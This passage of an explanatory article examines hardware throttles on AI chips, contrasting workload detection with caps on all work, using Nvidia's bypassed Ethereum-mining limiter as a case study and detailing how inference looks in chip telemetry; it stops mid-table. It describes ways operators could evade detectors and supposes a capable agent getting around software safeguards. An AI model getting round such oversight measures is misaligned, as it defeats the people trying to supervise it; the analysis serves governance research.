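# Can an AI chip recognise the work it should slow down, or must a throttle slow everything?

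## What are the two ways to limit a chip's speed for AI?

A throttle on an AI chip limits how fast the chip can work, and is built into the chip or the low-level software that controls it. Chips already throttle themselves, for instance by lowering their clock speed when they get too hot. In the last few years, researchers and advocates have also proposed using throttles to limit how fast AI systems run.

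Engineers can limit a chip's speed for AI in two ways. The chip can try to detect what type of program it is running and slow only the restricted type, which is how Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards from 2021. Or the chip can cap its own speed whatever program it runs.

Slowing only the restricted work requires workload detection. A workload is the program, or mix of programs, that a chip is running, with its pattern of arithmetic, memory use and communication. Detection means inferring the kind of workload from signals such as memory traffic, power draw, temperature and clock speed. Many of these signals come from telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself. A workload-agnostic throttle caps all programs, so it needs no detection, but it also slows permitted work such as weather forecasting. A selective throttle is a compromise. It limits one hardware resource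 that some programs need far more than others, so those programs slow the most without having to be identified.

### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built to do many thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once, whereas an ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly. Most AI runs on accelerators such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Their work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point, and their speed in FLOP per second. The most advanced models run in data centres that house tens of thousands of accelerators (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). There is a choice between the two kinds of throttle because the same GPUs can also simulate airflow over a wing, model how a drug binds to a protein or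 render a film.

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the network, scores the result, adjusts every weight slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, such as when accelerators generate a chatbot's answer to a question.

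A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Inference with the model has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it.

These phases strain different parts of the chip because they do different amounts of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. Suppose one layer of a model is a square table of *n* × *n* weights, each stored in two bytes. Passing a single token through the layer takes *n*² multiplications and about *n*² additions, or about 2*n*² operations. The chip must also fetch 2*n*² bytes of weights from memory, so it does about one operation per byte. If 1,000 tokens of a prompt pass through together, the chip still fetches the weights only once but does 1,000 times as much arithmetic. The ratio then rises towards 1,000 operations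 per byte, though it is somewhat lower in practice because the tokens' own data has to move too.

This ratio is called arithmetic intensity. A data-centre accelerator can do well over a hundred operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that does 1,000 operations per byte is therefore limited by the arithmetic units and is called compute-bound. If it does only one operation per byte, those units sit idle most of the time while data arrives, and the program is memory-bound. Prefill is usually compute-bound and decode usually memory-bound, although companies that serve many users decode for them in batches, which raises the intensity. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of Nvidia's A100 chip in which one of the on-chip memories was made up to eight times slower to respond. Decode lost 80 percent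 of its speed, while prefill lost almost none because the chip had enough other arithmetic to do while it waited.

Many scientific programs are also compute-bound or memory-bound, so a chip cannot identify a language model from its arithmetic intensity alone.

An AI agent runs a model in a loop. The model reads a task and writes out an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. Ordinary software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop can run for hundreds of rounds. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) characterises agents by their ability to work from a high-level goal, plan over a long period and act directly on the world. The accelerator's work, however, is still a series of prefills and decodes with gaps between them. A throttle that slows inference lengthens the model's part of each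 round, but not the time spent carrying out actions.

### Why anyone would limit inference

The laws that regulate AI by computing power apply to training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither attaches any duty to inference, and argues that this leaves a widening gap, because a model can gain ability after training by reasoning for longer, sampling many answers, or working inside an agent's loop. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ when it can spend more computation on each answer.

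The most specific proposal for a speed limit comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for a hard legal limit on the rate of computation behind an AI system's outputs, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any output, including training. The cap on total computation is meant to stop AI from becoming too powerful, and the rate limit is meant to stop it from "operating too quickly". Aguirre worries that people cannot supervise systems that work hundreds of times faster than they do.

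This limit applies to a whole AI system rather than to a single chip. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators doing inference, so 10²⁰ corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. The rate is the computation that went into the system's next output, divided by the time since the last one. On that definition, agents that read one another's output count towards the same total, while chips that answer unrelated questions for unrelated users would seem to count separately. No single accelerator can measure that total. Aguirre suggests enforcing the limit by restricting which chips may connect to each other, "or by more sophisticated means", but leaves the details open.

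Ma and colleagues, engineers at Princeton University, instead consider a throttle in the chip itself. They imagine a capable model running as an agent with broad access to a computer system, where it might get around any software safeguard but could not reach the hardware. Whoever runs the throttled model could either accept the same quality of output at a slower pace, which "buys time for investigation", or keep the pace by switching to a smaller, weaker model. Ma and colleagues count either result as a reduction in risk. The argument for the second depends on the smaller model being safe, which becomes harder to assume over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If language models followed the same trend, a fixed limit would permit ten times as much capability per FLOP after about two and a half years.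 Aguirre accepts that the limits might have to come down as methods improve.

Another motive is economic. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes taxing the use of highly capable AI in response to mass unemployment, arguing that the amount of inference tracks how much human work the systems displace. The tax would need the same sort of meter as a throttle, and would raise the same problem of telling the targeted work from the rest.

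### Proposals that restrict training instead

Many plans for controlling AI through its chips do not restrict inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let people keep using today's models. Monitors would first determine whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes training from inference and other work, using readings that Nvidia's chips already provide.

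Other proposals draw the boundary differently. In their summary of a podcast interview about a policy programme called Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox list a rule that companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that would run only models approved by an international authority.

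A detector that works for one of these rules may not work for another. A treaty on training requires a detector that can tell training from inference. It matters little if that detector confuses inference with a fluid simulation, since both are allowed, but a detector used to enforce a speed limit on inference has to tell them apart. Good results at spotting hidden training are therefore weak evidence that a chip could recognise the inference it is supposed to slow. A rule on research is even harder to enforce from inside a chip, because an agent writing code for a customer can run the same network in the same way as one writing code for the company's next model.

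### Two kinds of error

A detector produces a false positive when it flags permitted work and a false negative when it lets restricted work through. The false positive rate is the share of permitted workloads that it flags.

A detector's two kinds of error harm different people. If it misclassifies a climate model as a language model, the climate scientist waits longer for results and perhaps pays for more hours of computing. If it misclassifies a language model as a climate model, the AI system runs at full speed, and the people the limit was supposed to protect lose that protection. The operator, meaning whoever controls the chip and its software, may welcome this second error. It is also less likely to be reported, because a scientist whose job has slowed down will complain, while an operator who has avoided the limit has no reason to mention it.

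Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a day, of which 9,000 are permitted at full speed and 1,000 are restricted. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector slows 90 permitted jobs a day. If it also misses 5 percent of the restricted jobs, 50 of those run at full speed. Making the detector more sensitive will generally catch some of those 50 but slow more than 90 permitted jobs. A workload-agnostic throttle is the extreme case, with no false negatives and a false positive rate of 100 percent, because it slows every job.

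The 5 percent in this example assumes that the detector's mistakes are random, which they won't be if the operator is trying to cause them. Reuel and colleagues mention customers who add noise to their hardware use, or who split one job across several accounts or providers. They list as an unsolved problem whether anyone can reliably sort workloads into training, inference and non-AI work. They also call export controls, which keep advanced chips from some countries regardless of what buyers intend to do with them, "a blunt instrument" with a high potential to harm legitimate users. A general throttle would be milder than a ban on sales, since the chip still works, but it could also harm legitimate users because it slows all work.

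### Kind, amount and permission

People who discuss chip limits often treat three separate questions as one: what kind of work is running, how much of it is running, and who may lift the limit.

In their study of cloud companies, Heim and colleagues distinguish the type of a workload from the amount of computation it uses. They argue that a provider could probably determine both from the billing and technical data it already holds, without reading the customer's code. The amount is easier to establish, since a chip can count its operations without identifying their purpose. But a count from one chip gives little information about the whole job. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses tamper-proof caps on the FLOP a device may perform, and notes that an operator could split a large training run into pieces that each stay below the cap. An operator could similarly spread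 inference over more chips.

The kind of work can be recognised from outward signals, but the operator can also declare it and let someone check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that check into confirming that declared uses are what the operator says they are and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software or configuration it is running, can help with the first part. With a trustworthy declaration, a chip could stay slow by default and speed up for work that has passed a check.

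Someone then has to control the throttle. Ma and colleagues would let a trusted outside authority switch theirs on with a cryptographically signed message. Aguirre describes chips that need a new licence after a set amount of training or inference, and adds that the licence could require signatures from several governing bodies, so that no single one controls it. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that if a monitoring system can also enforce, several parties should have to approve each enforcement action. A government or company that could slow a rival's data centres on its own authority would hold considerable power over that rival, whether the throttle slowed AI alone or every program on the chip.

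## How did Nvidia's limiter recognise Ethereum mining, and why did it fail?

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards in bulk. A graphics card is a circuit board that carries a GPU and its own memory, and Nvidia sold its GeForce cards mainly to video gamers. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, reported that a single top-end card could earn a miner about $15 a day, and that gamers were finding cards sold out. Nvidia responded with a limiter that detected mining for Ethereum, the main currency these miners wanted, and roughly halved the mining speed.

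The limiter recognised Ethereum mining reliably, and testers found no game or professional program that it slowed. But a mistake by Nvidia gave some miners full speed back within weeks, and by May 2022 mining software had defeated the limit on most models.

### What the miners' program did

Ethereum's network keeps a shared ledger of transactions and adds to it one block at a time. Until September 2022, miners competed to add the next block and earn new coins. A miner combined a summary of the block with a trial number and put both through Ethash, a hash function that scrambles its input into an unpredictable number of fixed length. If the result fell below a threshold, the miner won. Otherwise, the miner tried another number. Nobody knew a better method than trial and error, so earnings rose in proportion to the number of hashes a miner computed per second. Graphics cards compute tens of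 millions of hashes per second, and miners measure this speed in megahashes (millions of hashes) per second, or MH/s.

The designers of Ethereum wanted people to be able to mine on ordinary hardware. Ethereum's hash function, Ethash, therefore depends on memory, which a specialised chip cannot speed up nearly as much as arithmetic. *EIP-1057*, an Ethereum proposal to replace Ethash, estimates that a specialised chip might be about 1,000 times as efficient as a general one at Bitcoin's hash function, which consists of simple arithmetic, but only about twice as efficient at Ethash.

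The memory holds a large table of pseudo-random data, the same for every miner. In the specification, the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, the table starts at about 1 gigabyte and grows by about 8 megabytes every 30,000 blocks, or roughly every five days. By February 2021 it had reached about 4.4 gigabytes. The fast cache inside a GPU holds only a few megabytes, so the table has to sit in the card's main memory, as *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021) explains. For each trial number, the card then does the following:

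1. It hashes the block summary and the trial number into 64 bytes, and puts two copies side by side to make 128 bytes of working data, called the mix.
2. It uses the mix to calculate a position in the table, and fetches the 128 bytes stored there.
3. It scrambles the fetched bytes into the mix, with one multiplication and one simple bitwise operation for every four bytes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made 64 reads. It then condenses the mix to 32 bytes, hashes once more and compares the result with the threshold.

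Each position depends on the data from earlier reads, so the card cannot fetch ahead. *Time-Variant Proof-of-Work Using Error-Correction Codes* (2020) likewise notes that the mix is random, so nobody can predict which part of the table comes next. A GPU keeps busy during the wait by working on thousands of trial numbers at once, but they all share the same memory, so mining speed depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second.

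Memory bandwidth gives an estimate of a card's Ethereum mining speed. Each hash takes 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes. The RTX 3060, the first card with the limiter, has a 192-bit memory bus that carries 15 gigabits per second on each line, or 360 gigabytes per second in total. Dividing by 8,192 bytes gives about 44 million hashes per second. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* gives the card's normal rate as 40 to 45 million.

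The same calculation works reasonably well for other Nvidia cards. In the table below, memory specifications for the RTX 3070 and 3080 come from TweakTown, and their mining rates come from Smith and Cutress. Both figures for the CMP 170HX, a card Nvidia made only for mining, come from Xing (2025), *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*.

| Card | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth divided by 8,192 bytes | Reported rate without a limiter |
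|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 360 GB/s | 44 MH/s | 40–45 MH/s |
| RTX 3070 | 448 GB/s | 55 MH/s | 62 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 | 760 GB/s | 93 MH/s | 98 MH/s |
| CMP 170HX | 1,493 GB/s | 182 MH/s | 164 MH/s |

Two of the reported rates are higher than the calculated maximum, probably because miners often ran the memory faster than its rated speed. Doing so would make sense only if memory limited their mining rate.

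Ethash is thus extremely memory-bound. Its main loop does about half an arithmetic operation per byte fetched. Even with the hashing at the start and end, the total is far less than the chip could do while it waits for data. Language-model decode is usually memory-bound too, but it reads the model's weights in the same order for every token, whereas Ethash reads tiny pieces from all over its table. A miner's card also repeats this work for weeks without a break, while a game's workload changes with every scene.

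### What Nvidia disclosed and what outsiders inferred

Nvidia never published the design of its detector. Its announcement of 18 February 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, states only that the card's drivers (the software the operating system uses to control it) would "detect specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining rate by around 50 percent.

Nvidia said slightly more about how it would stop people from removing the limiter. Bryan Del Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, wrote on Twitter that there was a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS, the firmware that starts the card up. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) quotes that message along with Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert, who said that a bypass would need Nvidia's private key. Nvidia signs its drivers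 and firmware with this key and the card checks the signatures, so an owner cannot simply write a driver that leaves the limiter out.

The detector had to detect whether a program was mining, and the handshake had to ensure that the detector was present. A throttle that slowed every program would not need the detector, but it would still need something like the handshake.

Most writing about the detector is inference. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, argued that Ethereum mining was easy to tell from games and even from other computing, because it is limited by memory bandwidth and consists almost entirely of random memory reads. This is good reason to think a detector could use the memory pattern, but it does not show that Nvidia's did. Smith and Cutress had earlier described the driver as detecting the mathematics passing through the chip, but did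 not know whether it then lowered the clock speed or held back part of the hardware. A user on Reverse Engineering Stack Exchange guessed that the driver looked for the loops of the hash function in steps 1 and 4, in an answer they labelled "mostly speculative". The questioner objected that the limiter was said to act on memory accesses.

The cards' measured behaviour is better evidence of how the limiter worked. TechPowerUp (2021) reported that the first version of the RTX 3060 began mining at 40 MH/s and then slowed to its limit, while a revised version ran at about 21 MH/s from the start. The delay may mean that the detector had to monitor a program for a while before classifying it, but TechPowerUp attributed it to a poorly implemented check in the driver.

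According to Smith, the first version also checked the width of the link between the card and the rest of the computer. Mining machines often hold many cards on narrow links, whereas a gaming computer usually has one card on a wide link. This part of the evidence for mining was therefore circumstantial, because it indicated who probably owned the card rather than what program it was running.

### From half speed back to full speed

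The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. With the limiter working, it mined Ethereum at 20 to 25 MH/s.

The first report of a workaround was wrong. On 10 March an anonymous Twitter account posted a picture of RTX 3060 cards running at 45 MH/s, and technology and cryptocurrency sites reported that Chinese miners had broken the limiter. The Block asked miners and found none who had seen a working bypass. The cards in the picture were mining Conflux, a currency the limiter did not cover, and a second picture from the same account showed Ethereum mining at 25 MH/s. Minehan told The Block that only an Nvidia employee with a new driver and signed firmware could get round the limit.

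Four days after that article, it emerged that Nvidia had supplied the driver itself. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that a test version for developers lacked part of the limiting code. Because Nvidia had signed the driver, the cards accepted it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter has been cracked* reports that two users reached 46 and 47 MH/s, the card's full speed. Nvidia confirmed that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies were already in circulation and the driver had no expiry date. At first it helped only some owners, because it ran on Windows, while most large miners used Linux, and the checks on how the card was installed still worked. According to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*, miners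 soon got round those checks in machines with several cards.

Nvidia could not repair the cards it had already sold, so it changed the new ones. From mid-May 2021, revised RTX 3060s carried firmware that did not work with older drivers, including the faulty one. Nvidia then extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, and labelled them Lite Hash Rate (LHR). It left out the RTX 3090, which at $1,500 was less popular with miners. It also did not try to limit cards bought before the limiter existed. Smith and Cutress had pointed out in February that owners of those cards could keep using the old drivers.

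The revised limiter held mining to about half speed for roughly three months. In August 2021 a new release of NBMiner, a popular mining program, reached up to 70 percent of full speed on LHR cards. TechRadar described this as working around the limiter rather than unlocking it, and noted that the program's recommended setting was 68 percent. In Wccftech's figures, an RTX 3060 Ti mined at about 40 MH/s with the new release, compared with 60 for the same model without a limiter. NBMiner recovered only part of the lost speed, which suggests that the limiter was still acting on it some of the time. If so, the weakness was in how the limiter detected or slowed mining, since the signature checks had not failed.

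On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a cryptocurrency mining company, announced software that removed the limit on Ethereum mining on most LHR cards. The RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 MH/s, up from 85–88 with the earlier workaround, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. A few owners of other models reported no improvement. Two newer cards, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte version of the RTX 3080, had a third version of the limiter that this software did not unlock. NiceHash recovered 90 percent of full speed on those cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

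This helped miners for only four months, because on 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a method of adding blocks that involves no mining, according to the Ethereum project's page on *Dagger-Hashimoto*, the forerunner of Ethash. Nvidia then seems to have dropped the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported in October that an RTX 3080 Ti with the latest driver had reached 112 MH/s in an ordinary mining program, twice its previous rate. Nvidia had not mentioned the change in its release notes.

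### Which other programs did it slow?

The limiter does not seem to have affected ordinary users. TechPowerUp reported no difference in gaming benchmarks between the revised RTX 3060 and earlier cards, and Smith had not seen the limiter trigger outside mining.

Puget Systems, which builds workstations for professionals, ran the most careful public test. In October 2021 it compared two RTX 3070 cards from the same manufacturer, one with the limiter and one without. The tests covered video editing, three rendering programs and two photogrammetry programs, which turn photographs into 3D models. The limited card was no slower in any of them, and if anything was slightly faster. Because it tested only one card of each kind, Puget Systems could not tell whether the difference came from ordinary variation between cards or from some change in the newer, limited model.

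These results show a low false positive rate on the programs that most buyers used, but not that the detector could tell mining from every other legitimate program. None of the published tests covered the hardest cases, which would be other programs that read small pieces of a very large table in an unpredictable order, as some database and graph-searching software does. Few people run such software on a gaming card, so Nvidia could have accepted some errors there without many complaints. A detector in a data centre would have to classify scientific and commercial programs of this sort much more often.

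The currencies the limiter covered changed over time. At launch it covered only Ethereum, and Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that the card mined other coins at full speed. Miners could therefore limit their losses by switching to whichever unrestricted coin paid best.

Nvidia later made the limiter broader. Notebookcheck's *The Nvidia GeForce RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate limiter* describes a miner's test in which mining Ethereum Classic, Ergo and Ravencoin was also much slower. The newer detector may have looked for something their algorithms share, such as heavy random reading of memory, or Nvidia may have added a separate check for each. KitGuru reported that when NiceHash removed the limit on Ethash in May 2022, the limits on other algorithms stayed in place, which suggests that at least some of the checks were separate. If Nvidia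 did check each algorithm separately, it would have had to add a check for every new coin that became worth mining.

### The cards made only for mining

Nvidia's plan combined the limiter with a separate line of cards for miners, called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), which had no display outputs and were therefore useless to gamers. In its announcement, Nvidia presented the CMPs as a way to serve miners without reducing the supply of GeForce cards. Smith and Cutress expected the CMPs to be more successful than the limiter because they did not depend on software that miners could defeat.

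The fastest of Nvidia's first four mining cards, the 90HX, mined at 86 MH/s using 320 watts, while an unlimited RTX 3080 mined at 98 MH/s using 224 watts. Miners could also resell an RTX 3080 to gamers, which they couldn't do with a mining card. According to Xing, Nvidia's quarterly revenue from mining products in its 2022 financial year was $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million. The total of $550 million was about 2 percent of the company's revenue that year. Xing estimates, from assumed prices and an assumed split between models, that Nvidia sold roughly 460,000 to 640,000 of the cards.

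Nvidia limited the CMP 170HX, a later and more expensive model, in the opposite way to its GeForce cards. It let the card mine at 164 MH/s but reduced its performance in general computing. This needed no detector, because Nvidia slowed kinds of arithmetic that mining hardly uses. The result is close to what a selective throttle would do. Users may still be able to get round such a limit, even though it doesn't have to recognise the work. Xing tested whether owners could put the cards to other uses after Ethereum mining ended, and found that software changes alone raised the speed of standard 32-bit arithmetic more than 15-fold. Language-model inference more than tripled in speed in some number formats.

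### Why an easy target was still hard to hold

Nvidia had about the easiest detection problem a chipmaker could hope for, because its engineers knew in advance what the restricted work had to do. Ethash was public, and every miner had to compute the same function. Miners could rewrite the program that computed it, but the network would reject the results if the program skipped any of the 64 reads or read the wrong data.

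Changing the algorithm itself would have required Ethereum's developers and users to agree on a replacement. *EIP-1057* proposed one, ProgPoW, whose arithmetic would have changed at random about every two minutes. This would have made mining harder to recognise for any detector that relied on a fixed sequence of instructions, but Ethereum never adopted it. ProgPoW would still have kept the pattern of 64 random reads, although each read would have been twice as large. The operator of a language model has far more freedom to change the computation, since many different models and ways of running them produce useful output.

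Miners had a strong financial reason to keep trying to bypass the limiter. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 at full speed earned about $5 a day in profit in March 2021. At its list price of $329, the card would pay for itself in about 66 days. Halving the mining rate would extend that to a little over four months, which was discouraging but still a good return if prices held. Demand for unlocking software was strong enough that criminals distributed malware disguised as it. PC Gamer also reports that a hacking group called Lapsus$ threatened in early 2022 to publish a bypass if Nvidia did not meet its demands.

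Mining software displays its hash rate, so a developer trying to get around the limiter could also see within moments whether a change had helped. Once one developer succeeded, everyone else only had to download the result. Nvidia's countermeasures took longer, because a stronger limiter in firmware reached only cards the company had not yet made. An AI operator trying to avoid a throttle would get the same quick feedback from tokens produced per second.

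The limiter failed in March 2021 mainly because Nvidia mistakenly released a signed driver that switched it off, and had no way to make existing cards reject that driver. The failure had little to do with recognising mining. The same mistake would have disabled a throttle that slowed all programs, if a signed driver could switch that off too. Either kind of throttle therefore needs a reliable way to cancel old software, and cards sold without one will remain a problem for as long as people use them.

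### Did the limiter do enough for Nvidia?

The limiter can be seen as a modest success, because it only had to last until miners lost interest and it very nearly did. Nvidia had promised only to halve the mining rate, and said that its aim was to get more cards to gamers. For the year after May 2021, miners who bought the revised cards got less than full speed on Ethereum. Even with the August workaround, an RTX 3080 Ti mined at only about three-quarters of the rate it would later reach. NiceHash unlocked the rest just four months before Ethereum mining ended.

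Buyers seem to have taken the limit seriously. Notebookcheck noted in 2022 that older cards without the limiter often sold for more second-hand, and miners would have had little reason to pay extra if the workarounds had made the limit irrelevant. Nvidia also had a commercial motive beyond helping gamers. After an earlier mining boom collapsed in 2018, used cards flooded the market and hurt its sales. Smith suggested that if fewer GeForce cards went to mining farms, fewer would later be resold in competition with new ones.

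It is harder to show that gamers benefited. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that card prices had been falling steadily since at least the start of that year, before the limiter was fully unlocked. That is consistent with the limiter having helped, but mining was also becoming less profitable. TechPowerUp concluded in October 2022 that the limiter had failed to improve matters, and that only the crash in cryptocurrency prices and the end of Ethereum mining had reduced demand. Nobody can observe what prices would have been without the limiter, so its effect on them remains uncertain. But the premium on unlimited cards suggests that the limiter made limited cards less attractive to miners, which was Nvidia's immediate goal.

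A safety limit on AI would be harder to make effective than Nvidia's limit on mining. Nvidia could tolerate a card that mined at 70 percent of full speed, because its owner was still a paying customer and the harm was a somewhat worse shortage of graphics cards. Nvidia could also expect the mining boom to end. Someone who throttles AI systems so that people can supervise them cannot count on operators losing interest, and the operators who try hardest to escape the limit may be the ones it is most important to restrict.

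## What does a chip see when a language model or an agent runs?

Inside the chip, a running language model is a long series of matrix multiplications, with smaller operations in between and a lot of reading from memory. The chip's counters can record how busy its arithmetic units are, how many bytes it moves and how much power it draws. These readings don't show that the numbers represent text, so a detector has to infer that from the pattern of the work. That pattern depends at least as much on how the operator runs the model as on the model itself.

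### One request, step by step

Take Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, and suppose a user sends it a prompt of 4,096 tokens. Software turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. In prefill, the chip stacks these lists into one large table and passes the table through the model's 32 layers, which all have the same structure. In each layer, the chip does the following:

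1. It multiplies the table by a matrix of weights, which gives every token three new lists of numbers called its query, key and value.
2. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and uses the results to blend their values. This step is attention, and it lets the model interpret a word in light of earlier ones.
3. It multiplies the result by another matrix, and then by the larger matrices of the feed-forward network, which holds most of the model's weights.

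The chip keeps the keys and values of every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This KV (key-value) cache grows with the length of the text. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that it takes up 537 megabytes for this prompt. A text 32 times as long would need 17.2 gigabytes, more than the model's weights take up.

Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. In decode, the table has only one row, for the newest token. That row still passes through every layer, so the chip reads all the weights again, along with the KV cache. For an answer of 250 tokens, it goes through the whole model about 250 times.

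### The arithmetic for 8 billion weights

In 16-bit format the model occupies 16 gigabytes, and each token takes about 16 billion operations. Decode for one user therefore does about one operation per byte if we count only the weights, like the single layer in the earlier example. Decoding for many users together raises the ratio, just as a longer prompt does in prefill. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives the general rule that, in a 16-bit layer, the number of operations per byte equals the number of tokens the chip processes together.

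Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. According to the online course page *roofline performance modeling*, its arithmetic and memory are in balance at 153 operations per byte, which implies that the memory delivers about 2 terabytes per second. The table below gives the shortest possible times for the 8-billion-weight model, calculated from these figures.

| Work | Operations per byte | Time to read the weights | Time for the arithmetic |
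|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 user | 1 | 7.8 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Decode, 128 users | 128 | 7.8 ms | 6.6 ms |
| Prefill, 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | 7.8 ms | 210 ms |

With one user, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. With 128 users, arithmetic and memory use are close to balanced. During prefill, the memory is mostly idle.

The KV cache lowers the ratio in the middle row. Each user has a separate cache, so the chip can't read it once for the whole batch, as it does the weights. If each of the 128 users has 2,048 tokens of text so far, the chip reads about 34 gigabytes of cache at every step, more than twice the size of the weights. When the cache reads and the arithmetic for attention are included, the ratio falls from 128 operations per byte to about 43. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) questions the common assumption that arithmetic limits decode once the batch is large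 enough.

*PAPI* (2025) found the same division in OPT-30B, an older open model. Larger batches made its weight layers compute-bound, while attention stayed memory-bound. The study also tested speculative decoding, in which a program guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them all at once. With 32 users, guessing more than six tokens ahead made the weight layers compute-bound. An operator can therefore change the ratio of computation to memory traffic without changing the model or the number of users.

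The balance point also varies between chips, and is about 214 operations per byte for the H100 NVL, a newer Nvidia accelerator. By the weights-only calculation, a batch of 180 users would be compute-bound on the A100 and memory-bound on the H100. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes that this variation makes performance hard to predict from one generation of GPU to the next. For the same reason, a detector's thresholds would need adjusting for each chip.

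### One model, several signatures

A single model's signature can change greatly between prefill and decode. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) reports counter readings from an H100 running Llama 3 8B and three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. One counter measures the activity of the chip's processing units as a percentage of their maximum. It read 73 to 97 percent during the main matrix multiplications of prefill, and 6.5 to 12.7 percent during decode for one to eight users.

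A detector could easily separate those two ranges, but the gap can nearly close as the batch grows. When the researchers raised the batch to 32 users on Qwen3-14B, the counter rose to about 72 percent during decode, nearly as high as in prefill. Much of this activity was useless, because the H100 processes tokens in blocks of 64 rows. With 32 users, half of each block was empty, but the counter included the empty half.

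Prefill can also look like decode. If a prompt begins with text that the server has processed recently, the server can reuse the stored keys and values and process only the new text. Siavashi and colleagues found that the same matrix multiplication kept the processing units about 97 percent busy in an ordinary prefill and about 9 percent busy when nearly all of the prompt was already cached.

Operators have commercial reasons to move between these signatures. Nvidia advises operators who want the most tokens per second to make the work compute-bound, for instance with larger batches. Operators who want each user to get a quick answer run fewer requests at once, which makes the work memory-bound. Some servers mix one user's prefill with other users' decode in the same step. Others send the two phases to different accelerators, so a chip may run a language model all day without doing any decode.

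The two phases also rely on different hardware. In Ma and Forzani's simulation of an A100, cutting one of the on-chip memories to an eighth of its size reduced prefill speed by up to 80 percent but barely affected decode. Slowing the same memory's response mainly slowed decode instead. A detector that had learned to recognise only one phase would miss the other.

Training is easier to characterise than inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded its power draw ten million times a second. Each training step begins with a forward pass through the network and ends with an update to the weights. The update is mostly memory traffic, so the chip's power draw briefly drops, and they found that this made training stand out. A detector for training can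 check for this drop. Inference has no comparable event because it consists only of forward passes, which every neural network does when it runs.

### Other programs that do the same work

Scientists were multiplying large matrices on computers long before language models existed. Many newer programs have even more in common with a language model because they are also neural networks. The table compares some common uses of GPUs.

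| Program | What the chip mostly does | AI inference? |
|---|---|---|
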